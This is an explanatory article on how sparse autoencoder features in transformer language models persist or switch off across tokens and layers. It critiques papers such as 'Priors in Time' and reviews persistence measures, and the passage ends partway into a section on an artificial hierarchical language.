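# How features in language models turn on and off across tokens and layers

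## Tokens, layers and the dictionaries used to read them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Between input and prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. Their standard tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), splits one list of numbers into a small set of recognisable parts, called features, such as "this text is about volcanoes" or "this token is the word *when*". Features appear and disappear as the model processes a text, and researchers would like to know when each one appears, how long it stays and what becomes of it afterwards. The answers depend a good deal on how the model's computation is laid out and on the SAE's rule for counting a feature as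 present.

### The grid of activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector (its embedding) and then sends the vectors through the layers in order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process that interpretability researchers now mostly use. In it every token has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result. No layer overwrites the vector, so at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

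$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ means the residual-stream vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ means those vectors after the layer's attention output is added but before its MLP runs.

A text of T tokens in a model with L layers gives T × L vectors. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses all of them as training data. They fit in a table with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell holds an activation, which is the state of the model at that token and layer. An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones.

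Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between columns. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a "value" vector from each token's residual stream, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the residual stream of the receiving token. The weights determine which tokens the head draws on, and a separate pair of matrices determines what information it takes from them. In a typical language model, a causal mask sets the weights on all later tokens to zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) applies the same nonlinear transformation to each column separately. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say roughly that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform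 features and retrieve facts.

Features therefore persist differently across layers than across tokens. Whatever a layer adds to a token's vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel information, because they write out roughly the negative of what they read in. Nothing carries over directly from one token to the next at the same layer. If the cells for tokens 4 and 5 at layer 2 both contain "volcanoes", either an attention head copied it to token 5 from an earlier token's vector at a lower layer, or the model worked it out again from token 5 itself. A topic that appears to persist for fifty tokens has therefore been written separately into each token's vector.

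"Time" can mean position in the text or depth in the network. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it for position in the text, as does most work on slow and fast features. But layer 10 also runs after layer 9, so "the feature appears late" could mean late in the sentence or late in the network. Both senses apply to a finished model, whose weights no longer change, rather than to training, when features also form and drift.

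### Features and latents

Looking for meaning in the individual numbers of an activation mostly fails. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

The usual alternative is to look for directions in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these feature directions. Adding a concept's direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction (taking their dot product) gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present. The related superposition hypothesis is that a model represents many more features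 than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a projection onto one also includes a little of the others. Barez and colleagues count successful probes and steering experiments as evidence for the linear hypothesis and a list of nonlinear representations as evidence against it, and they treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. They define a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

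Researchers train a dictionary to estimate the directions, which aren't known in advance. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what such a dictionary learns, to distinguish it from the features that the model is thought to contain. Many papers use "feature" for both. The distinction matters for timing because a latent can switch off while the feature it estimates is still present.

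A sparse autoencoder has two halves. Let $x$ be the activation from one cell of the grid. Then

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number per latent, the pre-activation, by multiplying $x$ with a matrix and adding a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. What remains, $f(x)$, is the sparse code: a long vector with few non-zero entries, each giving the strength of one latent. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strength. Training minimises

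$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on using many latents and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that penalty counts. The two terms pull against each other, since a more accurate reconstruction generally needs more latents. For a sense of scale, McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, with roughly 16,000 or 256,000 latents each and a target of about 10 or 100 active at a time.

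The encoder takes only $x$ as input, with no separate information about the previous token or the layer below. A standard suite such as Gemma Scope 2 has a separately trained dictionary for every layer.

### When a latent counts as active

By convention, a latent is active when its entry in $f(x)$ is above zero. So $\sigma$ determines when a latent turns on, and four versions of it are in common use.

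| Rule | A latent is active at a token when | Can other latents switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | its pre-activation is above zero | No |
| TopK | its pre-activation is among the k largest at that token | Yes |
| BatchTopK | in training, its pre-activation is among the n × k largest in a batch of n tokens; afterwards, it is above one shared threshold | Only in training |
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation is above the latent's own learned threshold | No |

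ReLU is the oldest of these and has a known flaw. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that ReLU uses the same threshold to determine whether a latent fires and as the zero point for measuring its strength. If the pre-activation is high when a feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent, a threshold of zero makes the latent fire on many tokens where the feature is missing. Raising the threshold removes these false activations but underestimates the latent's strength when the feature is present. The penalty normally used with ReLU, the sum of all latent strengths (L1), worsens this underestimation by pulling every positive strength towards zero.

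Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used JumpReLU to separate deciding whether a latent is active from setting its strength. JumpReLU sets any pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves any above it unchanged. Their training penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Because a count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for training, so they estimated one from pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries both contained more latents that fire on over a tenth of all tokens than dictionaries of the older gated design did. These latents are rare (fewer than 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000) and tend to be harder to interpret, but they will probably appear near the top of any ranking of latents by how long they stay on.

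TopK removes the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the k strongest latents at each token and drops the rest, which fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the shrinking effect. But latents then compete, which affects when they turn on and off. A topic latent whose pre-activation stays the same from one token to the next will still go to zero if k other latents are stronger at the second token. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) avoids this by training with TopK and then switching to a JumpReLU threshold, so that each latent can be computed independently of the others.

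In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) pool the tokens of a training batch and keep only the strongest latent readings in the pool, so tokens with more content can use more latents. In their test, only one latent was active on some tokens and more than 80 were active on others, with the lowest counts on the marker that opens a text. After training, they replace the pool with one fixed threshold so that a latent's reading doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. They set the threshold by taking the smallest positive reading kept in each of a number of batches and averaging them.

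### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose an imaginary model with three layers processes the sentence "Volcanoes erupt when magma rises", with each word counted as one token. Each layer has its own JumpReLU dictionary, and every threshold is 1.0. Suppose also that someone has already matched the latents across the three dictionaries, which is a hard problem. The example uses two latents, one for the topic of volcanoes and one for the word "when", and all their readings are made up.

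| Latent and layer | Volcanoes | erupt | when | magma | rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, layer 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Topic, layer 2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Topic, layer 3 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Word "when", layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word "when", layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word "when", layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The topic latent turns on in layer 1 at the first token, "Volcanoes". Because of the causal mask, later words can't change that reading. At "erupt", the latent turns on only in layer 2. An attention head in that layer may have copied the topic from "Volcanoes", or the layer may have computed it from "erupt" alone, and the readings are consistent with both explanations.

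In layer 1, the feature never fires for more than one token at a time. In layer 2, it has two firing episodes of two tokens each, with a gap at "when", and in layer 3 it has one episode of four tokens. If the gap in layer 2 is ignored, the two episodes there count as a single episode of five tokens. The word latent lasts one token by either count, but it is active in both layer 1 and layer 2.

The topic latent's activation on "rises" is 1.4 in layer 2 and zero in layer 3. The word latent's activation falls from 4.0 to 2.1 and then to zero. These zeros may mean that the model no longer uses the information, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

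If the information really is gone, some component in layer 3 has cancelled it. (Along a row of the table no cancelling is necessary: it is enough that no attention head brought the topic to that token and nothing at the token produced it afresh.)

The feature may instead have fallen below the threshold. A pre-activation of 0.9 is shown as zero here, and the gap at "when" in layer 2, followed by 1.2 in layer 3, looks like such a case. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) found that activations in real models stay partly aligned with a latent's decoder direction after the token on which the latent fired.

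Another possibility is that layer 3 represents the same topic along a different direction, which this latent does not detect. Directions can also shift over the course of a text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports this for concepts such as factuality.

Finally, the dictionary may have missed the feature. The dictionary for the next layer may contain no latent for it, or the latent may have stopped firing altogether during training. Such dead latents made up 7% of the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, and as many as 90% in their runs without countermeasures. That largest dictionary had 16 million latents, but it still missed much of what GPT-4 relies on. When they fed its reconstructions back into GPT-4, predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A latent can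 also fail on particular tokens because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction, which is called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" because a latent for that one word fires instead. They add that retraining a dictionary on the same data from a different random seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, so the zero on "rises" might disappear with a different seed.

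## What a token-by-token dictionary assumes about time

An SAE's training loss, like its encoder, deals with one activation at a time. *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., ICLR 2026) argues that this amounts to assuming that the concepts present at one token are unrelated to those at the next. The paper then measures activations in two models and finds that the assumption is false. The algebra is sound, but it is much less clear that SAEs therefore give a wrong picture of how long features last, because an SAE whose loss makes a bad assumption can still produce codes that follow the text.

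### The loss as a statement of belief

Take a text of $T$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Write $z_t$ for the sparse code at token $t$ and $D$ for the decoder matrix. The SAE loss over the text is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t - D z_t\|^2 + \lambda\, R(z_t)\Big)$$

where $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Each term in the sum involves a single token. Shuffle the activations into random order and the loss doesn't change at all.

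A standard piece of statistics turns a loss like this into a claim about the world. In maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, one picks the codes that are most probable given the data. By Bayes' rule, that means minimising

$$-\log P(z \mid x) = -\log P(x \mid z) - \log P(z) + \text{constant}$$

The reconstruction error corresponds to $-\log P(x \mid z)$ if each activation equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise. The sparsity penalty corresponds to $-\log P(z)$. The prior $P(z)$ is the probability of a set of codes before observing the activations. Lubana and colleagues borrow this reading from the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, who used it in 1997 for sparse coding, the method SAEs build on.

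The penalty is a sum over tokens, and the exponential of a sum is a product. So the prior is

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t) - \tilde\lambda\, \tilde g(z_t)\big)$$

where $\tilde g$ stands for any hard rule such as "exactly k latents". In words, the probability of a whole sequence of codes is a product with one factor per token, and every factor has the same form. Statisticians call such codes independent and identically distributed. Independence means that if the "volcanoes" latent is on at token 4, this gives no information about token 5. Identical distribution means that token 500 is no more likely than token 5 to have many active latents.

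Suppose one latent has activations 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 over six tokens, and another has 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0. The L1 penalty treats each token independently, so it is 6λ for both, and the prior gives them equal probability. A reader of English would expect a topic to stay active over consecutive tokens, as in the first sequence.

The assumptions differ between types of SAE. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, the strength of every latent follows a Laplace distribution, in which probability falls off exponentially away from zero. With TopK, every set of k latents is equally likely, and a new set is drawn at each token. Taken literally, this is an extreme assumption. In a TopK dictionary with 16,000 latents and k = 100, a latent that is active at one token would have a 1 in 160 chance of being active at the next, so latents would rarely fire for more than one token in a row. With JumpReLU and BatchTopK,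 the number of active latents is also drawn at random at each token, from the same distribution throughout the text. For BatchTopK, that distribution must have mean k.

BatchTopK doesn't fit the formula perfectly, because when one token in a batch uses more latents, fewer are left for the others. Lubana and colleagues get independence between tokens by replacing the shared total with a fixed penalty per latent (a Lagrange multiplier). In a large batch the difference is slight.

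### What the activations look like

A prior of this kind is wrong if the codes at different tokens are related or if their statistics change along the text. Lubana and colleagues looked for both problems in the activations of two openly available models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

To see whether the statistics change, they estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at position $t$ from $M$ different texts, scaled each to length one and put the cosine similarities of all pairs in a matrix $G_t$. Their estimate of the dimension is

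$$\frac{M^2 - M}{\|G_t\|_F^2 - M}$$

where $\|G_t\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared entries. This is just one divided by the average squared similarity between two different texts. If all the activations point the same way, the result is 1. If they spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, it comes to about k. They had tried better-known measures of dimension, which turned out to be too expensive to compute or to level off.

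In both models the dimension rises steadily with position. The control was a stationary surrogate, which is artificial data whose statistics are the same at every position. It was made by shuffling the activations within each text, so that position 400, for example, held an activation from a random place in the text. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly flat. Shuffling guarantees this apart from sampling noise, so the control mainly shows how large that noise is.

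Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations get "denser" as a text goes on and take more concepts to explain. Their statistic doesn't quite support this, because it compares activations from different texts and doesn't measure how much a single activation contains. Suppose a large set of texts is divided evenly among 100 topics, and every activation at position 400 consists only of its topic's direction. If those directions are perpendicular, the statistic is about 100, even though one latent is enough to explain each activation. At position 2, before the topics have emerged, the activations would be more alike and the statistic would be lower. Some of the measured rise could therefore come from activations differing more between texts, without any single activation containing more concepts.

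They also computed the autocorrelation, measured as the cosine similarity between the activation at a token and the one 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary process, this similarity depends only on the distance between the two tokens. In both models, it also depended on the token's position in the text.

For this measurement, Lubana and colleagues used a different surrogate, made by replacing each entry in the table of similarities between all pairs of positions with the average for its lag. This removes any effect of position by construction, so the surrogate shows what stationary activations would look like and can't count as separate evidence. Raw cosine similarity also includes any component that all activations share, whatever the text. Lubana and colleagues subtract a mean in their next measurement but mention no such step for this one.

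That next measurement bears most directly on independence. They asked how much of an activation one can rebuild from the activations before it. For each text they took the $w$ activations preceding token $t$, formed every possible weighted sum of them and found the sum $c_t$ closest to $x_t$. The share of variance explained is

$$\frac{\sum_d \text{Var}(c_{t,d})}{\sum_d \text{Var}(x_{t,d})}$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in the activation and the variance is taken across texts. With a context of 500 tokens, the share reaches up to 80%.

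The weights in the sum are chosen after seeing $x_t$, so the 80% measures how much of the next activation the context's directions can express, not how much the context predicts. Adding directions raises this share even if they are irrelevant. Activations have 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% and 12% of a signal spread evenly over all dimensions. Lubana and colleagues plot a random-direction baseline and one that uses the first token. A stricter control would use 500 tokens from an unrelated text, since activations from any text tend to concentrate in some of the same directions.

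Still, we should expect activations at different tokens to depend on each other, because attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The measurements don't show how much of the 80% is specific to the particular text.

### Too few latents for the shape of the data

The preprint of *Priors in Time* also contains a proposition, missing from the ICLR version, about an SAE that must use only a few latents to describe activations that vary in many ways at once.

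Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface (a manifold), and the SAE uses exactly $K$ latents for each activation and reconstructs it with low error. Let $m$ be the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point $x$ without leaving the surface (1 on a curve, 2 on the surface of a ball). Lubana and colleagues state that if $K \le m$, some neighbourhood of $x$ contains two points with different sets of active latents. They call this support switching, because a code's "support" is its set of active latents.

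As long as the same K latents are active, the decoder can only produce weighted sums of K directions, which form a flat K-dimensional region. Activations that vary in more than K directions don't fit in that region, so either the reconstruction gets worse or the set of active latents changes.

This covers $K < m$ but not $K = m$, where the claim can fail. If the activations lie along a straight ray from the origin, then $m = 1$, and a single latent can reconstruct all of them by changing its strength, but it can't do this if they lie along a curved line.

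The preprint illustrates this with a conversation in which one speaker recounts his week, day by day. Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with other activations filling the gaps. (The arrangement and numbers are invented.) Neighbouring days are then about 51° apart, and $m = 1$. One SAE can use only one latent per activation and has learned one for each day. Another can use up to two and has learned four, which point east, north, west and south.

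| Day | Angle | Active with K = 1 | Active with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | Monday 1.00 | East 1.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | Tuesday 1.00 | East 0.62, north 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | Wednesday 1.00 | North 0.97, west 0.22 |
| Thursday | 154° | Thursday 1.00 | North 0.43, west 0.90 |
| Friday | 206° | Friday 1.00 | West 0.90, south 0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | Saturday 1.00 | West 0.22, south 0.97 |
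| Sunday | 309° | Sunday 1.00 | South 0.78, east 0.62 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days perfectly. The model's activations for Monday and Tuesday have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those for Monday and Thursday have −0.90. In the K = 1 code, both similarities are zero because no two days share a latent, so the code loses the order of the week. In the K = 2 code, Monday and Tuesday share the east latent and have a similarity of 0.62 again.

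The two dictionaries also give different measurements of how long latents stay active. If a text mentioned the days of the week in order, each K = 1 latent would be active on only one day, while the west latent would stay active from Wednesday to Saturday. The model's activations would be the same in both cases.

With K = 1, the support switches abruptly as one moves around the circle. With K = 2, the active pair still changes, but each latent has faded to zero by the time it drops out, so the codes just before and after the change are nearly the same.

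The K = 1 dictionary also reconstructs points between days poorly. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, it misses 19% of the activation's squared length. With 70 latents around the circle instead of seven, it misses at most 0.2%, and each latent covers an arc of only 5°. Interpretability researchers have often seen a similar effect in practice, called feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad one. Lubana and colleagues suggest that support switching arguably causes feature splitting. The circle example shows how it could, but they don't test this explanation against others.

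Applying the proposition to real text requires two more facts, one of which is the value of $m$ near real activations. The dimension statistic doesn't measure $m$. For seven isolated points on a circle, it estimates two dimensions, but $m$ is zero because there are no nearby points to move to. It is not known whether $m$ is above or below the number of latents a typical SAE uses per activation.

The other missing fact is how far activations move between tokens. The proposition is about nearby points in activation space, but the activations for consecutive tokens need not be close together. In "On Monday I cleared email", the activations for "Monday" and "I" may be far apart. If they are, many latents would change under any budget.

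### Why the codes can still follow the text

The independence result establishes that training gives an SAE no reason to prefer a latent that stays on over one that flickers. It doesn't establish that latents flicker. A prior describes codes before anyone has seen the data, and an SAE always sees the data. In the same MAP reading, the probability of the codes given the activations is

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid x_t)$$

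Each code depends only on its own activation, so two identical activations get identical codes whatever the prior is. But attention has added information from earlier tokens to each activation before it reaches the encoder. If the topic direction is strong at tokens 4 and 5, the encoder will detect it at both, and no term in the loss penalises the repetition.

A thermometer works in the same way. Each reading is independent of the one before, but a day of readings still traces a smooth curve because the temperature changes slowly. Similarly, some latents in ordinary SAEs have firing episodes that last for many tokens. Knowing that the temperature changes slowly would only help when the readings are noisy, so the independent prior should matter most when the evidence for a feature is weak. In the volcano example, the topic latent fell just short of its threshold at "when", which split its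 firing episode in two. An encoder that took neighbouring tokens into account, which an ordinary one can't, might have kept the latent on. If the missing preference for continuity causes errors, they should therefore appear as gaps in firing episodes.

*Priors in Time* itself contains evidence that ordinary SAE codes hold slow information. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations for short stories into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with roughly half of the signal. They then compared both parts with the codes of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs using CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1. The SAE codes scored 0.54 against the fast part and between 0.35 and 0.37 against the slow part. For comparison, a code designed to hold only what the context doesn't explain scored 0.19 against the slow part, about half as much. The SAE codes are clearly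 more similar to the fast part, but the paper goes too far when it describes their spectra as similar only to that part.

Only TopK SAEs fit Lubana and colleagues' description of SAEs as assuming that the number of active latents stays approximately constant over a text. BatchTopK fixes only the average number, and ReLU and JumpReLU don't fix even the average. In these three, if later activations do contain more concepts, more latents can cross the threshold there, and the count will rise along the text.

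An L1 or counting penalty sets the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity at token 500 as at token 5, and BatchTopK's single threshold has much the same effect. An SAE with a more realistic prior would penalize additional latents less at positions where the text has built up more information. This might improve reconstruction late in a text or make little difference. That depends on how much denser single activations become, which the dimension statistic doesn't show.

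Overall reconstruction error also shows little sign that the mismatch does harm. In the abstract of an earlier version for NeurIPS 2025, Lubana and colleagues reported that concept recovery and reconstruction quality both get worse over time, but the ICLR abstract no longer includes that claim. Their alternative to the SAE, Temporal Feature Analysis, predicts part of each activation from the context and so drops the assumption that whole codes are independent. On web text, it and a BatchTopK SAE both have a normalised error of 0.139. This average could hide a decline late in a text, but it suggests that two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well while dividing them up quite differently, so a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a latent's firing episodes match the feature's actual duration.

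The mismatch may also vary with depth. Most of the dictionaries in *Priors in Time* come from layers about halfway through each model. When Lubana and colleagues trained theirs at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, roughly 81% of the way through, the part predicted from context no longer dominated. They think this is because layers near the output have to produce a specific next token, and so probably discard contextual information that would interfere. They add that one could then argue that the assumptions of ordinary SAEs are right for deep layers but not for early and middle ones.

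## Measuring how long a feature stays on

The simplest way to measure how long a feature stays on is to count the consecutive tokens on which its latent fires, but the result depends on the dictionary's threshold. Projecting later activations onto the latent's decoder direction avoids the threshold but still requires a dictionary. Comparing whole activations at different positions requires no dictionary but doesn't show which feature lasted.

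### Counting firing episodes

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, use the plainest definition. If a firing episode starts at token $s$ and ends at token $e$, its length is

$$\psi = e - s + 1$$

They average $\psi$ over all of a latent's episodes to get one number per latent, then take the mean or median of these numbers over the latents in a layer.

Suppose a latent has these invented readings on ten tokens: 0, 0, 1.2, 0.9, 0, 1.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0, 0. A strict count finds one episode of two tokens and one of three, an average of 2.5. But the zero at the fifth token may only be a near miss, like the gap at "when" in the volcano example. Bridging one-token gaps merges the two episodes into one of six tokens, including the gap, which more than doubles the latent's measured persistence.

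The effect is so large because bridging adds a token to the total and also removes an episode from the count. If the strict average is $\psi_0$, and a one-token gap separates a share $q$ of the strict episodes from the next one, the bridged average is

$$\psi_1 = \frac{\psi_0 + q}{1 - q}$$

In the example $q$ is one half, and the formula gives 3 / 0.5 = 6.

Real latents have fewer such gaps. For a typical latent, Cagnetta and Acevedo found a gap after 5–11% of strict episodes, though the figure ranged from 1% to 15% in individual layers. Bridging the gaps raised a layer's mean persistence by 10–44% but did not change the order of the layers. Comparisons between layers are therefore more reliable than absolute durations.

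The durations are short. In Gemma 2 2B, the strict average rises from 1.1 tokens in the earliest layer to 1.8 deeper in the network. Some latents average tens of tokens per episode, but fewer than 1% of those measured in any layer average more than 25, even with gaps bridged. The texts were only 150 to 225 tokens long, so the measurements could not show whether a latent stays on for a whole chapter. The averages also leave out most of each dictionary. They cover only the 1,000 most frequently active latents in each layer, because rarer ones have too few episodes for a stable average.

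This count is also biased toward latents that fire often. If a latent is active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, independently at each token, its episodes last $1/(1-f)$ tokens on average. A latent that fires at random on half of all tokens therefore has a persistence of 2, which is higher than the average for latents in Gemma 2 2B.

To rule this out, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' activations within each text, which keeps the number of times each latent fires but destroys the order. After shuffling, persistence stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 at every depth. The latents they selected also fired about equally often in all layers, on 3–7% of tokens on average. So the rise from 1.1 to 1.8 depends on the order of the tokens, although it is less than one extra token per episode.

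### The signal along the decoder direction

An episode ends at the first zero. To follow the signal beyond it, Luo and colleagues use the projection $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot x^{(t)}$, where $x^{(t)}$ is the activation at token $t$ and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, scaled to length one. Their empirical persistence at lag $\tau$ is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

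The condition $f_j^{(t)} > 0$ selects tokens on which the latent fires. The denominator is how much the average projection on those tokens exceeds the average over all tokens, and the numerator is the excess that remains $\tau$ tokens later. For example, if the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 on tokens where the latent fires, and 2 at positions 16 tokens later, then $R_j(16) = (2-1)/(5-1) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the excess remains.

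A threshold still determines which tokens count as the start, but $R_j$ still includes a latent's signal if it later drops just below that threshold. However, $R_j$ also includes everything else that lies along the direction. Features in superposition overlap, so a related feature can keep the projection high after the original one has gone. A feature can also disappear and return. If a text mentions volcanoes every thirty tokens, the volcano latent will have a positive $R_j$ at lag 30 even if the model keeps no trace of the topic between mentions.

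Luo and colleagues calculated $R_j$ at lags from 1 to 512 tokens in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model from EleutherAI. They used BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest a smaller dictionary inside a larger one. They kept only latents that fired at least 256 times and had enough later tokens at every lag.

For comparison, they made spliced documents by joining sentences from different Pile documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. Each sentence still made sense, but the text had no continuing topic. They call this a shuffled control, but Cagnetta and Acevedo's shuffle moves tokens around within one text.

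The median $R_j$ was still clearly above zero at a lag of 512 tokens in natural documents, but it fell to about zero well before that in spliced ones. Luo and colleagues fitted a power law, $R_j(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, and obtained $\beta \approx 0.32$ for natural text and 0.87–0.92 for spliced text. By these fits, each time the lag doubles, $R_j$ falls to about 80% of its previous value in natural text and to a little over half in spliced text. At lag 512, $R_j$ is about 14% of its lag-1 value in natural text and less than half a percent in spliced text.

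This is good evidence that the signal depends on the document as a whole. It is weaker evidence that the model carries a feature forward, because splicing removes both a topic's continuity and repeated mentions of it. Cagnetta and Acevedo's shuffle keeps the repeated mentions and removes only their order. Applying this shuffle to $R_j$ would show how much of the long tail comes from documents returning to their subject.

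### Using earlier latents to correct later reconstructions

If a feature outlasts its latent's firing, the SAE's reconstruction should lack some of it on the following tokens, and the latent's earlier reading should help to fill it in. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding a contribution from the readings $\tau$ tokens earlier to the ordinary reconstruction $\hat{x}^{(t)}$:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{\text{dec}}\big(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\big)$$

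Here $\odot$ multiplies each earlier reading by that latent's own weight. A latent can add only to its own decoder direction, and its weight is the same for all tokens. Luo and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each lag on 200 documents. They then measured the share of the SAE's squared error that the correction removed on 100 other documents.

At lag 1, the correction removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M with a BatchTopK SAE and 0.61% with a Matryoshka SAE. At lag 32, it removed 0.22% and 0.13%, respectively. On Gemma-2-2B, it removed about 0.40% at lag 1 and 0.02% at lag 16. When the earlier readings came from spliced documents, the correction made reconstructions slightly worse. At lag 1, between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, so for most latents, a higher earlier reading predicted that the current reconstruction was missing more of that latent's direction.

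The improvement is real but very small. The BatchTopK SAEs miss about 7% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations and 27% in Gemma-2-2B's, so the correction at lag 1 recovers roughly 0.06% and 0.1% of the variance. A more flexible correction might recover more. This one can't, for example, add a topic direction after a feature for a related word has fired. Even so, the result suggests that gaps in firing episodes distort measurements of duration much more than they harm reconstruction.

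### Comparing whole activations

Autocorrelation does without latents altogether. For layer $\ell$, Cagnetta and Acevedo define

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{T-\tau}^{(\ell)} \cdot \phi_T^{(\ell)}\big]$$

where $\phi_T$ is the activation at the last token of a text, $\phi_{T-\tau}$ is the one $\tau$ tokens earlier, and the average runs over texts. Before taking the dot product, they subtract the mean activation at each position and rescale the activations so that their average squared length is 1. This removes whatever all texts have in common at a given position. (Lubana and colleagues found that similarity also depends on where in the text a pair of tokens stands, so a different reference token could give a different curve.)

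The formula is easiest to interpret for the tokens themselves. If each token is represented by a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else, the dot product of two lists is 1 when the tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. Subtracting the means and averaging then gives the probability that two positions hold the same token, minus the probability of a match by chance. If deeper layers represent features as fixed directions, $c_\ell(\tau)$ measures how much more often than chance two positions share features, with stronger features counting for more. A feature whose direction changes from one position to another adds little, however long it stays on.

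Summing over lags gives one number per layer, the integrated autocorrelation:

$$\chi_\ell = \sum_\tau c_\ell(\tau)$$

A layer can have a high value because a few strong features last a long time or because many weak ones do, and neither formula distinguishes these cases.

### An artificial language with known hidden variables

In ordinary text, nobody knows which features a model ought to represent at each token. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore began with an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model, where these features are known. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of five rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which produces 32 tokens by the end. The symbols before the last round are hidden variables, and each one generates a stretch of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. There are 32 possible symbols per position and eight rules per symbol. No pair can come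 from two different symbols, so the tokens determine all the hidden variables.

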